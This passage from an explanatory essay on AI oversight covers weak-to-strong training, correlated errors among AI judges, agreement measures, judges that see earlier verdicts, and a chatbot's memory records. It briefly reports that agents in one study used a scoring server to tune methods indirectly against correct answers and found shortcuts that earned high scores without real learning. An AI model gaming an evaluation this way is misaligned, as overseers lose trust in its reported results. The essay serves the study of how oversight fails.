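However, the students did repeat some of the supervisor's errors. Agreement was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if some of the shared answers are wrong. In the example, the models agree on 83 questions but the supervisor is right on only 70, so they must share at least 13 errors. Some of these may be on hard questions that the student would have got wrong anyway. But there is also evidence that training taught students the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best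 moment raised PGR by 15 percentage points, though the researchers could identify that moment only by using the correct labels. Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did.

The researchers then added a confidence loss, a term in the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the label contradicts it. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with the supervisor less often, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. The method made smaller students slightly worse. It also reinforces the student's existing answers, so it is unlikely to correct a mistake that the student and the supervisor share.

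Burns and colleagues warn that copying may be easier to avoid in their experiments than in future models. Future models will probably have learned a lot about how people judge things, whereas the large models in the experiments may have learned little about the mistakes small models make.

### Relying less on the supervisor

Later methods try to identify when the supervisor is worth following. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains why this depends on the student. In its analysis, a student inherits only errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best, because a less accurate one may make mistakes that the student won't learn.

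*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to estimate which questions the student can already answer, so that the student needs the weak labels less often. With GPT-2 as supervisor, this raised PGR above what the confidence loss had achieved, from 61% to 65% on science questions (SciQ), from 27% to 35% on commonsense questions (CosmosQA), and from −11% to 15% on yes/no questions (BoolQ). The negative figure means that the confidence loss had left the student worse than its supervisor. *Trust Functions* (2026), whose method also tries to learn when to trust the supervisor, warns that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the student later faces unfamiliar kinds of data.

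The largest reported gain came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 look for better training methods. A small Qwen model supervised a larger one on predicting preferences between chatbot replies. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

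The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned the PGR. They therefore used the correct answers indirectly to choose their methods, and an overseer would not have those answers for questions beyond her ability. Some agents also found shortcuts. In the mathematics data, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could score well by choosing it, without using the supervisor's labels or the student's knowledge.

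The best method also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but not code. The researchers tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the 0.5-point improvement was within the noise.

Another approach uses no human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. On a task that language models do much better than people, the method reached 80% accuracy, as good as training on correct labels, while five human annotators averaged 60%. But it can find only distinctions that are already prominent in the model. It failed, for example, when the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun.

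Someone's opinion may also be what stands out. In one experiment in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, with a prompt stating that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In another, the model had to judge whether political statements were true, but most methods separated the statements by political leaning instead.

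None of the methods tested was reliable, including those that train on easy questions with known answers and rely on the model generalising to hard ones. Combining several methods helped only partly. A method that uses no human labels can therefore still produce an echo, because sorting answers by what a character believes can be as consistent as sorting them by what is true.

### Measuring how much two judges agree

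The company might also ask two AI judges to check each of the reviewer's diagnoses. If both approve a diagnosis, the engineer will probably trust it more than if only one had. How much more she should trust it depends on how often the two judges make the same mistakes.

Two judges who are each right 80% of the time will often agree by chance. If their errors are independent, as in the earlier hunch example, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that actually occurs:

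k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the judges are right or wrong together 90% of the time, k is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

If the two judges agree 90% of the time, both are right in 75% of cases and both are wrong in 15%. When they agree on a yes/no question, they are right in 75 cases out of 90, or 83%, compared with 94% for independent judges. The second judge is as accurate as the first but adds only about 0.04 bits of information about the correct answer, compared with 0.18 for an independent judge.

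Error consistency counts two judges as agreeing even when they choose different wrong answers, and it ignores any probabilities they give. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects both problems with a measure called CAPA. For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each picked an answer at random according to its own probabilities. CAPA then subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy and rescales the result as above.

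### Similar models approve of each other

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right against Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the judged models, similarity and marks were still correlated for all nine judges, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

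This is probably because a judge without a reference answer compares each answer with the one it would have given. If the engineer's reviewer and the judge both tend to blame the cache, the judge will approve the reviewer's mistakes as well as its correct diagnoses.

Similarity between models also matters when one trains another. Across 12 pairs of models, students improved more on tasks where their errors differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor. The supervisor got some questions right that the student got wrong even after training on correct labels. The student trained by the supervisor answered 42% of these correctly, so it had learned something from the supervisor that it lacked before.

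Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

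Part of this trend may come from errors in the tests. When the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will tend to agree on the right one and be scored as making the same mistake. Both studies also predate today's strongest models.

### Adding more judges

Adding more votes helps less when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

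The weaker models in the vote explain part of this. But 15 independent voters who were each right 75% of the time would reach a correct majority on about 98% of yes/no questions. If most of the models were reasonably accurate, shared errors must have mattered too. Using the best single model instead isn't a ready solution, because identifying it requires known answers.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites Kohli's finding that nine leading AI judges together provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. A standard formula for the effective number of votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. By this formula, nine judges are worth two independent ones when ρ is about 0.44.

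Gorbett and colleagues studied false agreement, which occurs when two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate of false agreement is

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, they both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 8.8% (0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16). An overseer can lower this rate by choosing models that are less similar or more accurate.

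Choosing less similar models helped little. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using linear probes to read each model's verdict from its activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. An engineer who replaces an accurate second judge with a less accurate one from another company could end up with more shared errors.

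Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They ask each model separately about two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, both have accepted the false one, so counting these cases gives a minimum rate of false agreement. After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the contradictions alone established that at least 11% were.

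The test misses consistent errors. If both models accept that sixty-one is larger and reject that it is smaller, the test can't distinguish them from two models that are right. Training a model to avoid contradictions therefore makes the test less useful, even if the model becomes no more accurate.

### Judges that see earlier verdicts

So far the judges have worked separately, but a second judge often receives the first one's verdict, perhaps because a program passes the whole record along. Suppose two independent judges are each right 80% of the time, and the second is then shown the first verdict and adopts it in half of the cases where it would have disagreed. Like the system that copied the engineer's hunch half the time, the second judge now agrees in 84% of cases and is still right in 80%. k rises from 0 to 0.5, but checking the second judge's accuracy wouldn't reveal the change. The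 engineer could detect it by running the second judge on the same cases with and without the first verdict and comparing the agreement.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model is more likely to adopt a wrong answer from an outside source if it already finds that answer plausible. Among sources with the same error rate, the most harmful is therefore one that makes the mistakes the model was already inclined to make. This research concerns answers to questions, not verdicts on another system's work, but a judge probably weighs an earlier verdict in much the same way. If so, a verdict would do more harm when shown to a judge trained like the one that gave it than to a judge that tends to make different mistakes.

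Some of the movement may be justified, because an earlier verdict might point to a line of code that the second judge had overlooked. The engineer could show the second judge that line without the verdict and see whether the judge reaches the same conclusion.

### Does a new record add anything?

AI systems that keep records of their own conclusions face a similar problem, because the same judgement can enter the record many times. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) studied a chatbot called Lita that talked with nine of their colleagues for about a month. Lita stored observations about itself, each with a starting confidence of 0.3. When a new observation matched an old one, the program was supposed to raise the old one's confidence by 0.1 instead of storing a duplicate. An observation counted as settled when its confidence reached 0.7.

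The matching never worked because the program split observations into words at the spaces, and Lita wrote in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. Ikeda and Ishikawa therefore replayed all 184 stored observations with GPT-4o as the judge of whether two matched. GPT-4o merged only one observation (0.5%) when asked whether two described the same specific realisation, but 47 (25.5%) when asked whether the second was worth storing, given the first.

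Answering the second question is close to judging whether a record echoes earlier ones, but people couldn't answer it consistently. Two members of the team judged 100 pairs with the same instructions. One marked 36 pairs as redundant and the other marked 24, but only nine pairs were on both lists. They agreed on 58% of the pairs, when marking pairs at random at those rates would produce about 57% agreement. The excess agreement, calculated with the same formula as for the two judges, was 0.02. GPT-4o's verdicts also depended on the language of the instructions. On the same 398 pairs, it marked 5.8% as redundant when instructed in Japanese and 0.3% when instructed in English.

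Even a reliable redundancy check couldn't tell repetition from confirmation. If the engineer's reviewer finds the same database fault in two separate investigations, the second record may seem pointless to store, but it is evidence that the first was right. It may be no evidence at all, though, if the reviewer read the first record before writing the second. Lita's design didn't distinguish between these cases. The program put stored observations into later prompts, so Lita could have repeated an observation because it had just read it. If the matching had worked, the program would have raised its confidence in that observation each time. A safer design would record what the system had read before it wrote each entry, and raise confidence only when the new entry rested on new evidence.

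### Where these methods break

Most of these measures require knowing the correct answers. Burns and colleagues could count copied errors because they knew which of the supervisor's labels were wrong. An overseer who can't judge the cases herself can see that a model agrees with her, but not whether they are both wrong. She can use old cases whose true causes were discovered later, but those may be easier than the unsolved cases.

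A mixture of easy and hard questions can also make independent judges look as if they copy each other. Suppose two judges always get the easy half of the questions right, and each gets 60% of the hard half right, with independent errors. Each judge is then right 80% of the time overall. They are right or wrong together on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% of all questions. This gives a k of 0.25, even though neither judge has influenced the other. Calculating k separately for easy and hard questions would avoid this. Goel and colleagues found only a slight rise in similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain their main result. For the engineer, though, a shared weakness on hard faults matters as much as copying, because both judges in this example are wrong together 8% of the time, instead of the 4% expected from their overall error rates.

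Hiding earlier verdicts from a judge prevents it from copying them, but doesn't remove the habits that judges learned from the same data. If two judges both learned from programmers to suspect the cache, they may approve the same wrong diagnosis without seeing each other's work. A third judge with similar training would probably approve it too. The engineer would learn more by clearing the cache and checking whether customers still see the old prices.
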